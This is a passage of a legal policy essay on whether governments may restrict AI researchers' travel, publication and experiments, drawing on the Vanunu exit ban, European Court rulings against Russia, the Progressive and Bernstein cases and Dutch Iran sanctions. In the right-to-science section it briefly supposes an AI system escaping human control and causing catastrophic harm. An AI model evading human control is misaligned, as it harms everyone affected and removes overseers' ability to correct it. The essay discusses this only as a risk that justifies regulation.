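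Amnesty International called the restrictions arbitrary and contrary to the ICCPR, and stressed that they were not parole conditions, because Vanunu had served his full 18-year term. The judges wrote in 2004 that he had served almost all of it, and the dates in their judgment put his release about six months early. This hardly affects Amnesty's point, because the state used emergency powers rather than parole law and so could keep restricting him after his sentence would have ended.

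Vanunu married a Norwegian professor in 2015, and two years later Norway offered to let him live with her in Oslo, but Israel refused. His earlier asylum applications to Norway, Sweden and Ireland had failed because he was not in those countries when he applied, and the exit ban prevented him from going there. The draft AI treaty's promise of asylum for whistleblowers would be of little use to someone in his position. He also asked Israel to revoke his citizenship and expel him, without success. He told the court in 2013 that he could not live in Israel as "a convicted spy, a traitor, an enemy and a Christian", the news agency JTA reported.

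HaMoked, an Israeli human rights organisation, quotes a 2002 judgment, *Salah v. Minister of Interior*, in which Israel's Supreme Court held that the longer an exit ban lasts, the greater the infringement becomes. This seems to imply that the state should need stronger reasons each time it renews a ban. In the 2015 ruling the judges gave weight to the years that had passed, but they loosened only the ban on contact. The exit ban depended on the same three findings in 2019 as in 2004, and Vanunu could do little about any of them. He could not forget what he knew or see the evidence about its importance. He could have stopped announcing that he wanted to speak, but a man who wants to campaign against nuclear weapons also has legitimate reasons to speak.

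Breaking the orders also counted against Vanunu. In 2015 the judges justified caution by citing his history and earlier convictions, which included one for talking to foreigners in breach of the army's order.

Under the test in Article 12 of the ICCPR, the 2004 exit ban on Vanunu is fairly easy to defend. The state had a security aim and detailed evidence about Vanunu himself, and judges examined that evidence. The ban is much harder to defend after 20 years. It was reviewed regularly, but the reviews never required the government to choose between prosecuting him and letting him go. Vanunu could not take that argument to the UN Human Rights Committee, because Israel has not accepted its complaints procedure.

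### A researcher who has disclosed nothing

A government might well be able to show that an AI researcher who resigns to take a job abroad has unpublished know-how and that a rival could use it. But unlike Vanunu, she has not taken secret photographs, sent letters promising to reveal what she knows or filled notebooks with diagrams. On the Israeli court's reasoning, the state would have little evidence for the third finding, that she intends to disclose secrets.

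The government's lawyers would probably argue that her intention does not matter, because she would pass on tacit knowledge by doing her new job well. They may be right. But if a court accepted this argument, wanting to work abroad would be enough to justify restrictions, even without any wish to reveal secrets, and the government could use the same argument against almost any skilled employee with a foreign offer. Democracies that restrict named individuals for security reasons, including Britain and Israel, would then be restricting people for being good at their jobs.

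A court would also find it harder to assess an AI researcher's know-how. In Vanunu's case, experts could compare diagrams in a notebook with what a newspaper had published, but they could not do the same with her sense of which experiments are worth trying. The specific methods she remembers would probably lose their value faster than the plan of a nuclear plant, because training methods improve quickly. Her general skill might stay valuable much longer, but it is not a secret she took from her employer.

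Individual review would be much harder to provide for thousands of AI researchers than for one man. Feldman said he knew of no other case like Vanunu's, and the Supreme Court has had to consider it repeatedly for more than fifteen years. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If a government placed them all under exit bans and gave each person one hearing a year, with expert witnesses and secret evidence, its courts would have to hold about 20 hearings every working day. Officials would be strongly tempted to decide by job title instead of examining each person's case.

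## The case against exit bans: the European Court's state-secrets rulings

For decades Russia has stopped people from travelling abroad because of secrets they once handled at work, generally without considering whether they were likely to reveal them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the practice in 2006, 2011 and 2018. These judgments are the strongest legal argument against exit bans for AI researchers, at least in countries bound by Protocol 4, because the Court looked beyond procedure and found that the bans failed to protect the secrets.

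### The men and what they knew

Arkadiy Bartik started work in 1977 at Raduga, a Soviet state agency that designed rockets and space equipment. He was leading a team there when he resigned in August 1996 and handed back workbooks containing extracts from top-secret documents. A few months later his father, who lived in Germany, fell ill. Bartik applied for a travel passport, which Russians need for most foreign trips, and officials refused to give him one until 2001.

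Bartik said that he had seen almost no classified information since 1989. The Moscow City Court had evidence that other design agencies had not replied when asked whether some of the material was still sensitive. It upheld the ban anyway, relying on a Raduga director's testimony that his own agency's documents were still secret. When the ban expired, Bartik moved to the United States. He had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years, counting his time at the agency, as the European Court of Human Rights pointed out in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006).

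*Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011) concerned an army officer, Sergey Soltysyak, who had spent 20 years at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan and knew the settings and results of rocket tests. When he retired in 2004, the army destroyed the passport it had issued to him, and officials then refused him a new one until August 2009. He could still visit his father in Ukraine using his ordinary identity document, but he could not visit his aunt and uncle in Latvia.

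In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the Court heard ten similar complaints together. Five of the men had served in the army and four had worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The tenth, Gennadiy Berkovich, had worked for an institute that developed air-defence weapons. Some knew things a foreign government would obviously want, such as details of FSB informants. Aleksandr Burnayev, by contrast, had read a top-secret file about a theft a Russian had committed in Russia. Aleksandr Garkusha had spent little more than two years in the FSB, in his early twenties, and the ban then kept him in the country for five more years.

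### The Russian law and Russia's defence of it

Under a 1996 law, Russia could bar a citizen from going abroad if he had seen state secrets in the top categories and had signed a contract accepting the restriction. The ban could last up to five years from the day he last saw them, and a government commission could extend it to ten. The State Secrets Act of 1993 made consent to such restrictions a condition of access.

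Russia argued that the men had chosen their jobs and knew the terms. They had also received extra pay for their access to secrets, 20% of his salary in Soltysyak's case. The bans had fixed end dates, unlike the orders against Mordechai Vanunu, which Israel has repeatedly renewed.

Russia also argued that it could not protect its citizens in other countries, where foreign intelligence services or terrorists might abduct them for what they knew. This argument has some force because the government would not have to accuse anyone of disloyalty or prove that they wanted to reveal secrets. A government could make much the same argument about an AI researcher whose know-how would be very valuable to a hostile state.

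Finally, Russia told the Court that it was not unusual, because many countries had secret systems for controlling people who knew state secrets. It said the Netherlands forbade its intelligence officers and soldiers to visit certain countries, including Iran and Belarus.

### Why the Court found that the bans did not work

The Court accepted that Russian law provided for these bans, although officials had kept Soltysyak's ban in force about eight months longer than the law allowed. It also accepted that national security was a legitimate aim. Russia lost because it could not show that the bans were necessary.

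In Bartik's case the judges asked how a ban on all private travel would keep the information secret, and Russia had no answer. Bartik could have disclosed it in a letter or to a foreigner in Moscow. In *Soltysyak* the Court said more generally that a person can pass on secrets in many ways that require neither going abroad nor meeting anyone. If so, the ban fails the proportionality test's requirement that a measure be capable of achieving its aim, regardless of how valuable the secrets are.

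The judges drew support from the UN Human Rights Committee's view, in paragraph 16 of General Comment No. 27, that a state may not stop someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'". The word "merely" leaves room for a ban when the state has a further reason to keep the person in the country.

One could object that an exit ban might deter some leaks even if it left other routes open. Someone who wants to sell secrets may find it easier abroad, where they can meet buyers without being watched and their own country's police cannot arrest them. Russia does not seem to have argued this, and the Court did not address it. The objection is weak in a case like Bartik's, because he wanted to visit his sick father and nobody suspected him of planning to sell anything. It would be stronger against someone who had offered secrets for sale.

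The Court also rejected the argument that the men would be in danger abroad. It called the risk that someone would abduct Soltysyak "mere conjecture", because Russia had barred everyone with similar access and had not assessed the danger to him. In *Berkovich* the judges went further and called the argument disingenuous. If Russia had feared for the men's safety, it would have worried most while they were still working and had the latest information, but it had let them travel more freely then. Berkovich's institute had sent him to France, China and Greece twice each. Others had gone on private trips, including Burnayev, who took a holiday in the United Arab Emirates.

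The Moscow City Court tried to explain Berkovich's official journeys by saying that his work required him to go in person and that his employer could not send anyone who knew fewer secrets. That is a believable reason for sending him, but it also means that Russia was willing to take the risk when it wanted something from the trip. Even after Aleksandr Ilchenko had left the general staff of the army, officials had no objection to his travelling on missions for the Defence Ministry and objected only to his going on holiday.

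If an AI company sends its researchers to conferences abroad, their lawyers could make the same argument. A government that let a researcher speak at a conference in Toronto could hardly claim a year later that she was too much at risk to visit her parents there.

### Travel bans and censorship

In *Bartik*, the Court explained that the Soviet travel ban had once kept secrets in because the state also censored letters into and out of the country and forbade its citizens to meet foreigners unsupervised. After Russia gave up those controls, secrets could still leave by most routes even with a travel ban in place.

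The papers that Bartik signed at Raduga show the change. In 1989 he promised not to visit embassies or contact foreigners without permission, and acknowledged that he could not travel abroad except as the law allowed. By 1994 he had to report only non-professional contacts with foreigners and contacts with relatives who lived abroad or planned to move there. The 1994 undertaking did not mention foreign travel.

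If the Court is right about this, an exit ban would keep AI researchers' know-how in the country only if the government also controlled their communications. It would need to read their messages, listen to their video calls, check the code they shared and supervise their meetings with foreign visitors. Each of these measures would restrict other rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, and would need its own justification. Israel did combine an exit ban with a ban on contact with foreigners in Vanunu's case, but those restrictions applied to only one person.

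A court can say that an exit ban alone will not work, but supporters who add surveillance to make it work have to defend a far more intrusive system. The Court said that the ban had lost its function "in a contemporary democratic society", which suggests that it would not welcome a return to the Soviet combination of the two. Monitoring researchers' communications might also make the ban less necessary, since a government that could see what a researcher sent abroad would be more likely to catch her if she broke the law.

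However, the argument assumes that a person can put what they know in a letter or an email. This is true of a launch setting or an informant's name, but less clearly true of tacit knowledge.

### No look at the individual

Igor Boldyrev, one of the ten applicants in *Berkovich*, was an only son whose disabled parents lived in Tallinn, Estonia. While serving in the Russian army, he visited them more than ten times, each time telling his superiors the reason, dates and means of transport. He left the army in 2007. When he applied for a passport to keep visiting, he submitted medical certificates about his parents' health, but officials barred him from travelling abroad until January 2012.

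The Moscow City Court ruled in 2008 that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". His mother died in November 2009. He applied for a passport to attend her funeral and got no reply.

The European Court of Human Rights said that the Russian courts should have examined his request with particular care. They had checked only whether officials had followed the rules, not whether keeping him in Russia served any purpose. They could have considered a short, supervised visit of the kind he had made many times as a soldier. The Court requires a restriction on leaving to be justified for as long as it lasts, in light of the person's changing circumstances.

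Russia had a government commission that heard complaints about travel bans and could in theory have looked at individual cases. It confirmed Bartik's ban in 1998 without giving reasons. When Berkovich was refused a passport in 2005, he could not use the commission because it had stopped holding hearings in June 2004 and the government had since disbanded it.

In 2012, in a case that Ilchenko brought, Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the law but said that officials could not ban someone from travelling only because he had once had access to top-secret information. They also had to consider what exactly he knew, how secret it still was and why he wanted to travel. In the cases that reached Strasbourg, Russian judges continued to check only the formalities.

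A government that restricts AI researchers' movement cannot meet the requirement just by writing individual review into the law. Someone must also carry out the review, and a judge who knows little about machine learning may be tempted to do as the Moscow judges did: ask the employer whether the information is still sensitive and accept the answer. Employers have their own reasons for saying yes, particularly if the researcher is leaving for a competitor.

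### Why signing a contract was not enough

Russia's argument about consent was weakest in Bartik's case. The law that required a contract with a travel clause took effect one day before he left Raduga, and the last undertaking he signed contained no such clause. Soltysyak had signed a contract that did mention travel, and Russia said that this, his pay rise and his military rank made his case different. In 1997, Berkovich had also signed a clause restricting his right to leave the country for five years after he last saw secret documents, according to a European Court of Human Rights summary of the facts.

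The Court concluded that the *Berkovich* applicants' consent to the travel restrictions was neither clear nor fully voluntary. They had signed standard contracts whose terms they could not change, and they would have lost their jobs without a security clearance. The contract of one FSB officer, Sergey Samasadkin, provided that he would lose his access to secrets, and with it his job, if a relative applied to live abroad. The applicants' extra pay was for handling secret information and stopped when they left their jobs, so nobody paid them for the years they could not travel.

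This reasoning would apply if a government required a travel clause in many of the AI industry's employment contracts. A researcher who wanted to work on frontier AI would have to accept the clause or find another field. A company could make her consent more convincing by negotiating the clause separately and paying her for as long as the travel ban lasted.

Even consent might not save the ban. The European Court of Human Rights added that consent could not change its finding that the restriction had no connection with its aim. According to the Court's guide to Protocol 4, it is unclear whether a valid waiver would matter in such a case. American courts, by contrast, have been fairly willing to hold intelligence officers to the secrecy contracts they signed.

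The men's military status did not help Russia much either. The Court accepts that states may restrict soldiers' rights more than those of civilians, but Protocol 4 gives everyone the right to leave, and a restriction on a soldier must still be able to achieve its purpose. AI researchers at private companies are civilians, and many have never handled classified information, so a government that barred them from leaving would start with a weaker case than Russia did.

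### How unusual Russia was

In 2018 the Court found that, of the Council of Europe's 47 member states, only Russia still barred people from private travel abroad because they knew state secrets. The Council's founding members had never had such bans. Estonia, Poland, Hungary and other formerly communist countries had repealed theirs as they became democracies, and Azerbaijan was the last to do so, in 2005. Russia cited Dutch restrictions, but those covered only particular countries. The Court said that a state might need to keep people out of war zones, but that this was not comparable to forbidding them to leave the country at all.

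As a condition of joining the Council of Europe in 1996, Russia had also promised to end the restrictions "with immediate effect", apart from any that member states generally accepted. Breaking this promise made its position unusually weak. A state that introduced an exit ban for AI researchers would not have broken such a promise, but it would still need the particularly compelling justification that the Court requires when no other member state has a similar ban.

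The comparison is less one-sided for emigration. The Court recorded in *Soltysyak* that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine let people with knowledge of state secrets travel privately but could temporarily stop them from emigrating. It did not say whether those laws were compatible with Protocol 4. An AI researcher who takes a job abroad is usually emigrating, at least for a few years, so her government could cite these three countries as imperfect precedents.

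### What the rulings leave open

All three judgments concern men who wanted to visit relatives or take holidays after their jobs had ended. In Bartik's case, the Court noted that his journey had nothing to do with his former work. None of the men had accepted a job with a foreign weapons agency, so the Court has not decided whether a state may stop a rocket scientist from going to work for a rival's rocket programme, which is the closest parallel to an AI researcher joining a rival's laboratory.

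Aleksandr Yenin came closest to raising the question of work. He had become a lawyer after leaving the FSB, and he claimed €21,395 because the ban had stopped him from representing clients abroad. The Court rejected that claim because he had not shown any actual loss, but awarded him €5,000 for distress. It didn't discuss whether the state could restrict travel for work more than travel for pleasure.

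The rulings also leave room for a ban on a particular person for particular reasons. The Court objected to Russia's bans partly because they applied automatically. It has accepted other travel restrictions where officials examined the facts and kept reviewing them. The Court's guide cites a Romanian criminal case in which the authorities reconsidered a travel ban every 30 days over three months. In *Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (2022), which concerned a Danish law against entering areas where a terrorist group was fighting, the Court noted that the law exempted people on official duties and let others apply for permission if they had a good reason to go.

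A government might use these cases to design a narrower ban for AI researchers. It could apply the ban only to a researcher who had accepted a job at a laboratory linked to a hostile country's army, bar travel only to that country, and review the ban every few months. Limiting the destination would help the government's case, since in *Stamose v. Bulgaria* (2012) the Court called it "draconian" to bar a man from every foreign country because he had broken the immigration rules of one. But it would also make the ban easier to evade, because a researcher who could not fly from Munich to Beijing might fly to Dubai and go on from there. Israel's judges saw much the same difficulty in a partial ban on Vanunu.

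Such a government would still have to explain how keeping her in the country would keep her know-how there, and Russia lost because it could not. It would have to convince the judges that she could give the rival something by working in the laboratory that she could not give it by email or phone from home.

### Russia's response

Russia paid the compensation but did not change the law. In 2012 it reported that it had sent copies of the *Soltysyak* judgment to courts and ministries, and it later told the Court that a working group had drafted two new laws and several decrees. In 2018 the judges found no sign that the drafts had led to anything. They noted that Russia had failed to keep its promise for more than 22 years, and said that this, together with its failure to carry out the two earlier judgments, was inconsistent with its duty under the Convention to comply with the Court's rulings.

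The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises compliance with the Court's rulings. Its *Resolution CM/ResDH(2019)165* (2019) closed the individual cases of Bartik and Soltysyak because both were free to travel by then, but it left open what Russia had to change in its law.

Three months later, the Russian Ministry of Justice responded in its *Communication from the Russian Federation* (2019) but did not offer to repeal the bans. It relied on the Constitutional Court's 2012 ruling and on guidelines that told officials to consider, among other things, a traveller's purpose, the likely damage from disclosure and humanitarian reasons such as a relative's death. It also said a revived commission had granted 40 of the 116 complaints it received in 2018, up from 29 of 104 the year before.

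These figures suggest that individual review had become more than a formality for some people, but they cover only those who complained. The ministry said that refusals on secrecy grounds were about 0.02%, which would be roughly 1,000 people if it meant a share of the five million passports issued in 2018. The applicants in *Berkovich* had put the number of Russians affected by the restrictions at hundreds of thousands. Both figures could be true, because many people with clearances would not apply for a passport they expected officials to refuse. Meduza's *Russia says it's fulfilling its obligations as a member of the Council* (2019) disputed the government's claim that it had complied.

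The European Court of Human Rights kept receiving new complaints. One man wanted to visit his family in the United States and continue medical treatment in Germany. In 2018, a commission recommended that the Moscow police consider letting him visit a heart clinic in Munich once, but according to the Court, the police apparently did not follow the advice. In *Baranov v. Russia* (2020), the Court asked Russia to explain why it had barred a former FSB officer from leaving until 2021.

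Some of the later complaints came from people who had seen less sensitive material. The 1996 law covered only the top categories of secret, and in 2011 Russia's Supreme Court struck down an army rule requiring civilian staff with access to confidential information to ask permission before private trips. Yet according to the complaint in *Tobolich v. Russia*, the Interior Ministry restricted foreign travel in 2015 for all its employees with access to state secrets. The head of the Moscow police then ordered even staff with the "confidential" level of clearance to hand in their passports. In *Sedykh v. Russia*, a prison officer who had often gone abroad as a tourist said his service began advising its officers against all foreign travel in 2014, citing tension over Crimea.

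Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on 16 September 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. The European Court of Human Rights can still rule on events before that date, as it explained in *Pantenkov and Others v. Russia*, but a Russian scientist barred from travelling today cannot take the case to the Court. On bans of this kind, the Court's guide, updated in August 2025, still cites only the three judgments against Russia. The guide is selective, so the Court may have decided some of the later complaints in short judgments that follow the same reasoning.

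The rules inside Russia have since become stricter. In 2024 nine people linked to the Russian state told Reuters about a "chaotic" system of travel rules for officials, which applied even to countries that Moscow considers friendly. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that some departments did not let their employees go abroad (The Moscow Times, 2024). The main reason given was fear that foreign agents would trap officials and force them to reveal secrets. The Court had rejected a similar argument in 2018, partly because Russia let people travel while they still had access to secrets and stopped them afterwards. Russia has now partly removed that inconsistency by keeping some serving officials at home as well.

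## The case for freedom of research

Russia lost at the European Court of Human Rights partly because a man banned from travelling abroad could still send information by post. A government that accepts this reasoning might focus less on researchers' travel and restrict AI research itself. It could stop researchers from publishing an idea, forbid an experiment or keep certain people out of the field. All three controls affect the rights in Article 15 of the ICESCR, known together as the right to science.

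### What the right to science protects

Article 15 has only a few lines on research. The fullest interpretation is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020). The comment does not bind states, so its influence depends on its legitimacy, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*.

The Committee says researchers should be free to choose the aims and methods of their work, cooperate with colleagues at home and abroad, and share data with policymakers and, where possible, the public. They should also be free to question the ethics of a project and to withdraw from it for reasons of conscience. The same freedom therefore covers an engineer who wants to train a model and a colleague who refuses because she thinks it is dangerous.

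The Committee wants states to make it easier for scientists to travel in and out of the country. It lists core obligations that states must meet as a priority, including not restricting the movement of people, goods and knowledge more than Article 4 of the treaty allows. It also applies a strong presumption against new laws that reduce international collaboration. Even when it asks rich countries to counter brain drain, it says they should respect scientists' right to decide on their own careers.

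The Committee repeatedly cites the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers. The General Conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 13 November 2017 to replace one from 1974 (UNESCO, 2025). UNESCO described the new version as more explicit about human rights and ethical principles. It is not a treaty, so a researcher could not sue a government for ignoring it. UNESCO also considers open communication central to science because it gives the strongest guarantee that results are accurate. Open communication matters for AI safety too, since outside researchers would struggle to check a company's claim that its model was safe if the law forbade anyone to publish the methods.

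### How the same text supports restrictions

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts limits on freedom of research that meet the conditions in Article 4. It interprets those conditions as including a proportionality test much like the one for the right to leave.

The justification a state needs also depends on what it restricts. The Committee readily accepts limits on the applications of science, such as safety rules for products, and it accepts some limits on the research process, particularly to protect people who take part in a study. But it places a strict burden of justification on any state that limits the content of research. A cap on the computation in a training run looks like a limit on process, but the draft AI treaty's ban on teaching and publishing prohibited methods is a limit on content, so its supporters would have to meet the stricter standard.

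The Committee's account of the precautionary principle would help them somewhat, since it calls for action against unacceptable harm before scientists are certain about it. The Committee considers harm unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or falls on people whose rights nobody has adequately considered. An AI system that escaped human control could cause harm of all these kinds. The Committee also tells states to promote multilateral agreements against the gravest technological risks. Its examples include nuclear weapons and AI-based autonomous weapons, but not superintelligence.

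However, the Committee applies the precautionary principle more broadly to the uses of science than to research. In controversial cases it wants the risks made public, so that society can decide through open debate whether to accept them. This is awkward for both sides, because AI companies have not asked the public to accept the risks of their work, and a government that made dangerous research secret would hide the facts people need to judge the ban.

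### Academic freedom in EU law

In the EU, researchers can also rely on Article 13 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which scientific research shall be free of constraint and academic freedom shall be respected. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which is separate from the European Court of Human Rights, applied Article 13 in *Commission v Hungary* (C-66/18) in October 2020.

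In 2017, Hungary changed its higher education law so that foreign universities could operate there only if Hungary had an agreement with their home state and they also taught students in that state. The rules also applied to universities already in Hungary, including the Central European University (CEU). The CJEU's judgment records Hungary's complaint that the European Commission had brought the case only to help the CEU and for political reasons. The court rejected Hungary's objections to hearing the case, according to its press release. It found that Hungary had breached world trade law and EU market freedoms as well as academic freedom (Verfassungsblog, 2020). According to Kende and Puskas (2020), this was the first time a European court had interpreted what Article 13 protects for educational institutions in such a case.

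Hungary had set conditions that a particular university could not easily meet, without banning any subject, and a government could do much the same to an AI laboratory through licensing. But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. Trade and market rules provided that link in this case, but a purely national security measure might not have one. The ruling also came more than three years after the law. Khalesi (2026), in *Decline of academic freedom in Hungary*, describes the CEU's expulsion and calls the Commission's defence of academic freedom underwhelming.

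### Publishing an idea: the hydrogen bomb article

A researcher in San Francisco would rely mainly on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine, sent the US Department of Energy an article by freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued and won a court order blocking publication. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* counts it among the few court orders in American history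 that stopped a story from appearing.

The Act covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials had declassified it, so the government did not have to show that Morland had seen a secret document. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, it argued that information he had worked out for himself would still be secret, because Congress had wanted such information "classified at birth". Scher and colleagues cite this "born secret" rule as a precedent for AI research.

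In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from the disputed magazine article. But he found that it contained vital concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He saw no reason why people needed these technical details to debate nuclear secrecy.

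Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but later judges or voters could repair that. If he allowed it by mistake, he might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could repair. He called this the "disparity of risk" and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order until a full trial.

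The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin recorded that the magazine soon asked Warren to reconsider the order, arguing that the three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public. The government eventually dropped the case because the information had appeared elsewhere, and the article came out in November 1979, according to EBSCO. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

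That reasoning would help a government that wanted to suppress a dangerous AI method. Warren thought the Atomic Energy Act was the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. But he added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute.

The outcome is less encouraging for such a government, because the order delayed the article by only about half a year. Atomic weapons are also a fairly distinct subject, whereas developers use many of the same training methods for dangerous and harmless AI systems. A "born secret" rule for AI could therefore make ordinary computer science secret.

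### Publishing code: the Bernstein case

Encryption is a closer parallel to AI because researchers in both fields express many of their ideas as software that has both civilian and military uses. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export his academic paper, his code or even his instructions in English. They exempted the paper only after he sued.

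Under later rules, posting encryption code on the Internet usually counted as exporting it, but printing the same code in a book did not. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. It did not accept that code loses its protection as speech because it can also make a computer do something.

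The judges objected mainly to how the licences worked. Officials had no clear criteria, applications referred to the President could wait indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal. The dissenting judge, Nelson, thought encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who obtain it want to hide their messages and are not interested in the theory.

This opinion is not binding precedent. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that the court withdrew it in September 1999 and ordered a new hearing. The government relaxed its rules on publicly available code before that hearing. The First Amendment Encyclopedia treats an earlier district court ruling for Bernstein, from 1997, as the leading case on encryption.

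On the majority's reasoning, the First Amendment would protect a paper on AI training and probably the training code. It would protect a model's weights less, because people cannot read the billions of numbers that make up a finished model as they read code. A licensing system might still be constitutional if it had precise criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge, and if the government had to prove its case. The draft AI treaty would let one official change which research is legal, with immediate effect, which would be hard to reconcile with those conditions.

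### Running an experiment

States have found bans on experiments easier to justify than bans on thinking or writing, because people can still think and write about a banned experiment. The EU Charter protects scientific research in Article 13 but prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings in Article 3. A biologist in the EU may therefore publish a theory about how to clone a person but may not try to clone one.

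Governments have also controlled experiments by withholding funding. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. A funding pause would hardly affect frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of the work. A government would have to prohibit the experiments by law, as with cloning, and would need a stronger justification than for withholding funding.

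The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights uses drug control to show how research bans can go wrong. The drug-control treaties class some substances as harmful and medically useless, which has held back research on them. The Committee says some of these classifications lacked scientific support, since there is credible evidence that cannabis, for instance, helps against certain epilepsies. It says states should revise their policies regularly, and it treats a ban on research as a limitation that must meet the Article 4 conditions. A list of forbidden AI experiments would need revising much more often than drug policies do.

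Experiments are also harder to separate from ideas in AI than in biology. A cap on very large training runs resembles the cloning ban, because researchers could still develop and discuss methods on a small scale. If a government also banned small tests on ordinary computers, it would come close to banning the ideas themselves, because AI researchers usually find out whether an idea works by running it.

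### Admitting a person to a field: Iranians in the Netherlands

In December 2006 the UN Security Council told states to prevent Iran from obtaining knowledge that would help it develop nuclear weapons. The Netherlands responded by forbidding anyone to give such knowledge to Iranian nationals without an exemption from the education minister. A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor challenged the rule. All three lived in the Netherlands and had Dutch nationality, Univers reported. After losing on appeal, the government told the lower house of parliament that it would keep applying the rule to students who had not joined the case.

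On 14 December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the exclusion was discriminatory. Dutch News' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012) reported that the judges found "unconvincing" the government's main argument, that it could not obey the UN sanctions without treating Iranians differently. Other countries had obeyed the sanctions without doing so, so the judges did not have to choose between the UN's demand and the ban on discrimination. *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, a chapter on the case, discusses how the two relate.

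The Dutch foreign minister's *Regeling tot wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2013) then extended the permit requirement to people of every nationality, but they needed an exemption only for the most advanced subjects. It listed six at Delft University of Technology, including the physics of nuclear reactors. Bachelor's courses did not require an exemption, and for other courses the education minister had to grant one unless that particular person posed an unacceptable risk.

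This is fairly close to what the necessity and proportionality test demands, but the rule later became broader. The EU suspended the restrictions on sharing knowledge after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and they returned in September 2025. The Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Regeling tot wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2026) brought back the permit without distinguishing by nationality. The new list has fourteen entries, most of them much broader than before. One is advanced computer simulation and related computer science.

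The Netherlands is also planning a law that would affect AI researchers directly. Under the draft *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, which the Dutch government published in April 2025, officials would screen people before they gained access to sensitive technology at research institutions. Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken* gives AI as an example and reports that the screening would apply to new researchers and master's students who wanted to work with such technology, whatever their origin.

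By June 2026, the Dutch education minister was describing a law to screen researchers and PhD students from outside the EU where necessary (*Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid*, 2026). Yet the Dutch government warns in another official paper that measures aimed only at people from outside the EU are legally too vulnerable. A ministry memo recommended screening everyone who works or studies in a high-risk unit.

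Equality law can therefore stop a government from singling out one nationality, but the government may respond by checking far more people. It might also apply a neutral rule mainly to foreigners, as American prosecutors have been suspected of doing in cases against scientists with ties to China. The Dutch ruling would help an Iranian student whom a university rejected because of her nationality, but not one whom officials judged to be a personal risk after assessing everyone in the same way.

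### Researchers inside private companies

Most frontier AI researchers work for companies that already decide what their staff may publish. The ICESCR binds states, but the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says states must also stop private investors from unduly restricting scientific freedom. If a contract limits what a researcher may publish, the state should ensure that the limit is reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. A company could probably defend a rule that protected its trade secrets for a few years, but a rule that hid evidence of danger would be harder to defend.

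American constitutional law gives less protection to a researcher at a private company, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, but a company usually owns what its employees write. If the company wanted to publish and the government objected, the company could raise its own First Amendment claim, as a magazine publisher did in 1979.

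In Europe the position is less certain. Article 13 of the Charter does not confine freedom of research to universities, but *Commission v Hungary* was about universities. The 2013 Dutch permit requirement expressly covered knowledge that companies passed on, but the 2026 version covers only higher education institutions and academic hospitals. A person barred from a university laboratory might then learn similar things at a company, so a court could reasonably ask whether the restriction achieved its aim.

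A state ban on a research subject restricts a researcher more than a contract in which she gives up the right to publish. A government might argue that the ban adds little to the contract, and this is partly true while she stays in her job. But her employer can claim only its own secrets, and she can resign and study the same questions at a university. The state ban would apply there too, and a "born secret" rule would cover ideas she had after signing the contract.

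### Whether anyone has a right to impose the risk

Supporters of strict controls can reply that nobody has a right to expose other people to catastrophe without their consent. A chemist who wants to test explosives in a block of flats cannot justify it to the neighbours by citing freedom of research. If a training run could kill everyone, then everyone is an involuntary participant in the experiment, and the Committee's concern for the consent of research participants seems to apply to them too. Warren's disparity of risk also supports strict controls, because extinction, unlike a mistaken ban, cannot be reversed.

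This is a strong argument, but Warren relied on more than the size of the danger. He had a particular article and detailed statements from experts, and the government asked him to remove only some technical passages. Without evidence of that kind, the argument would justify banning any research that someone could connect to a terrible outcome. He also said that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite opinions about the article, and experts on AI disagree at least as much. A ban also harms people if it delays a medicine or prevents researchers from learning how to make AI systems safe.

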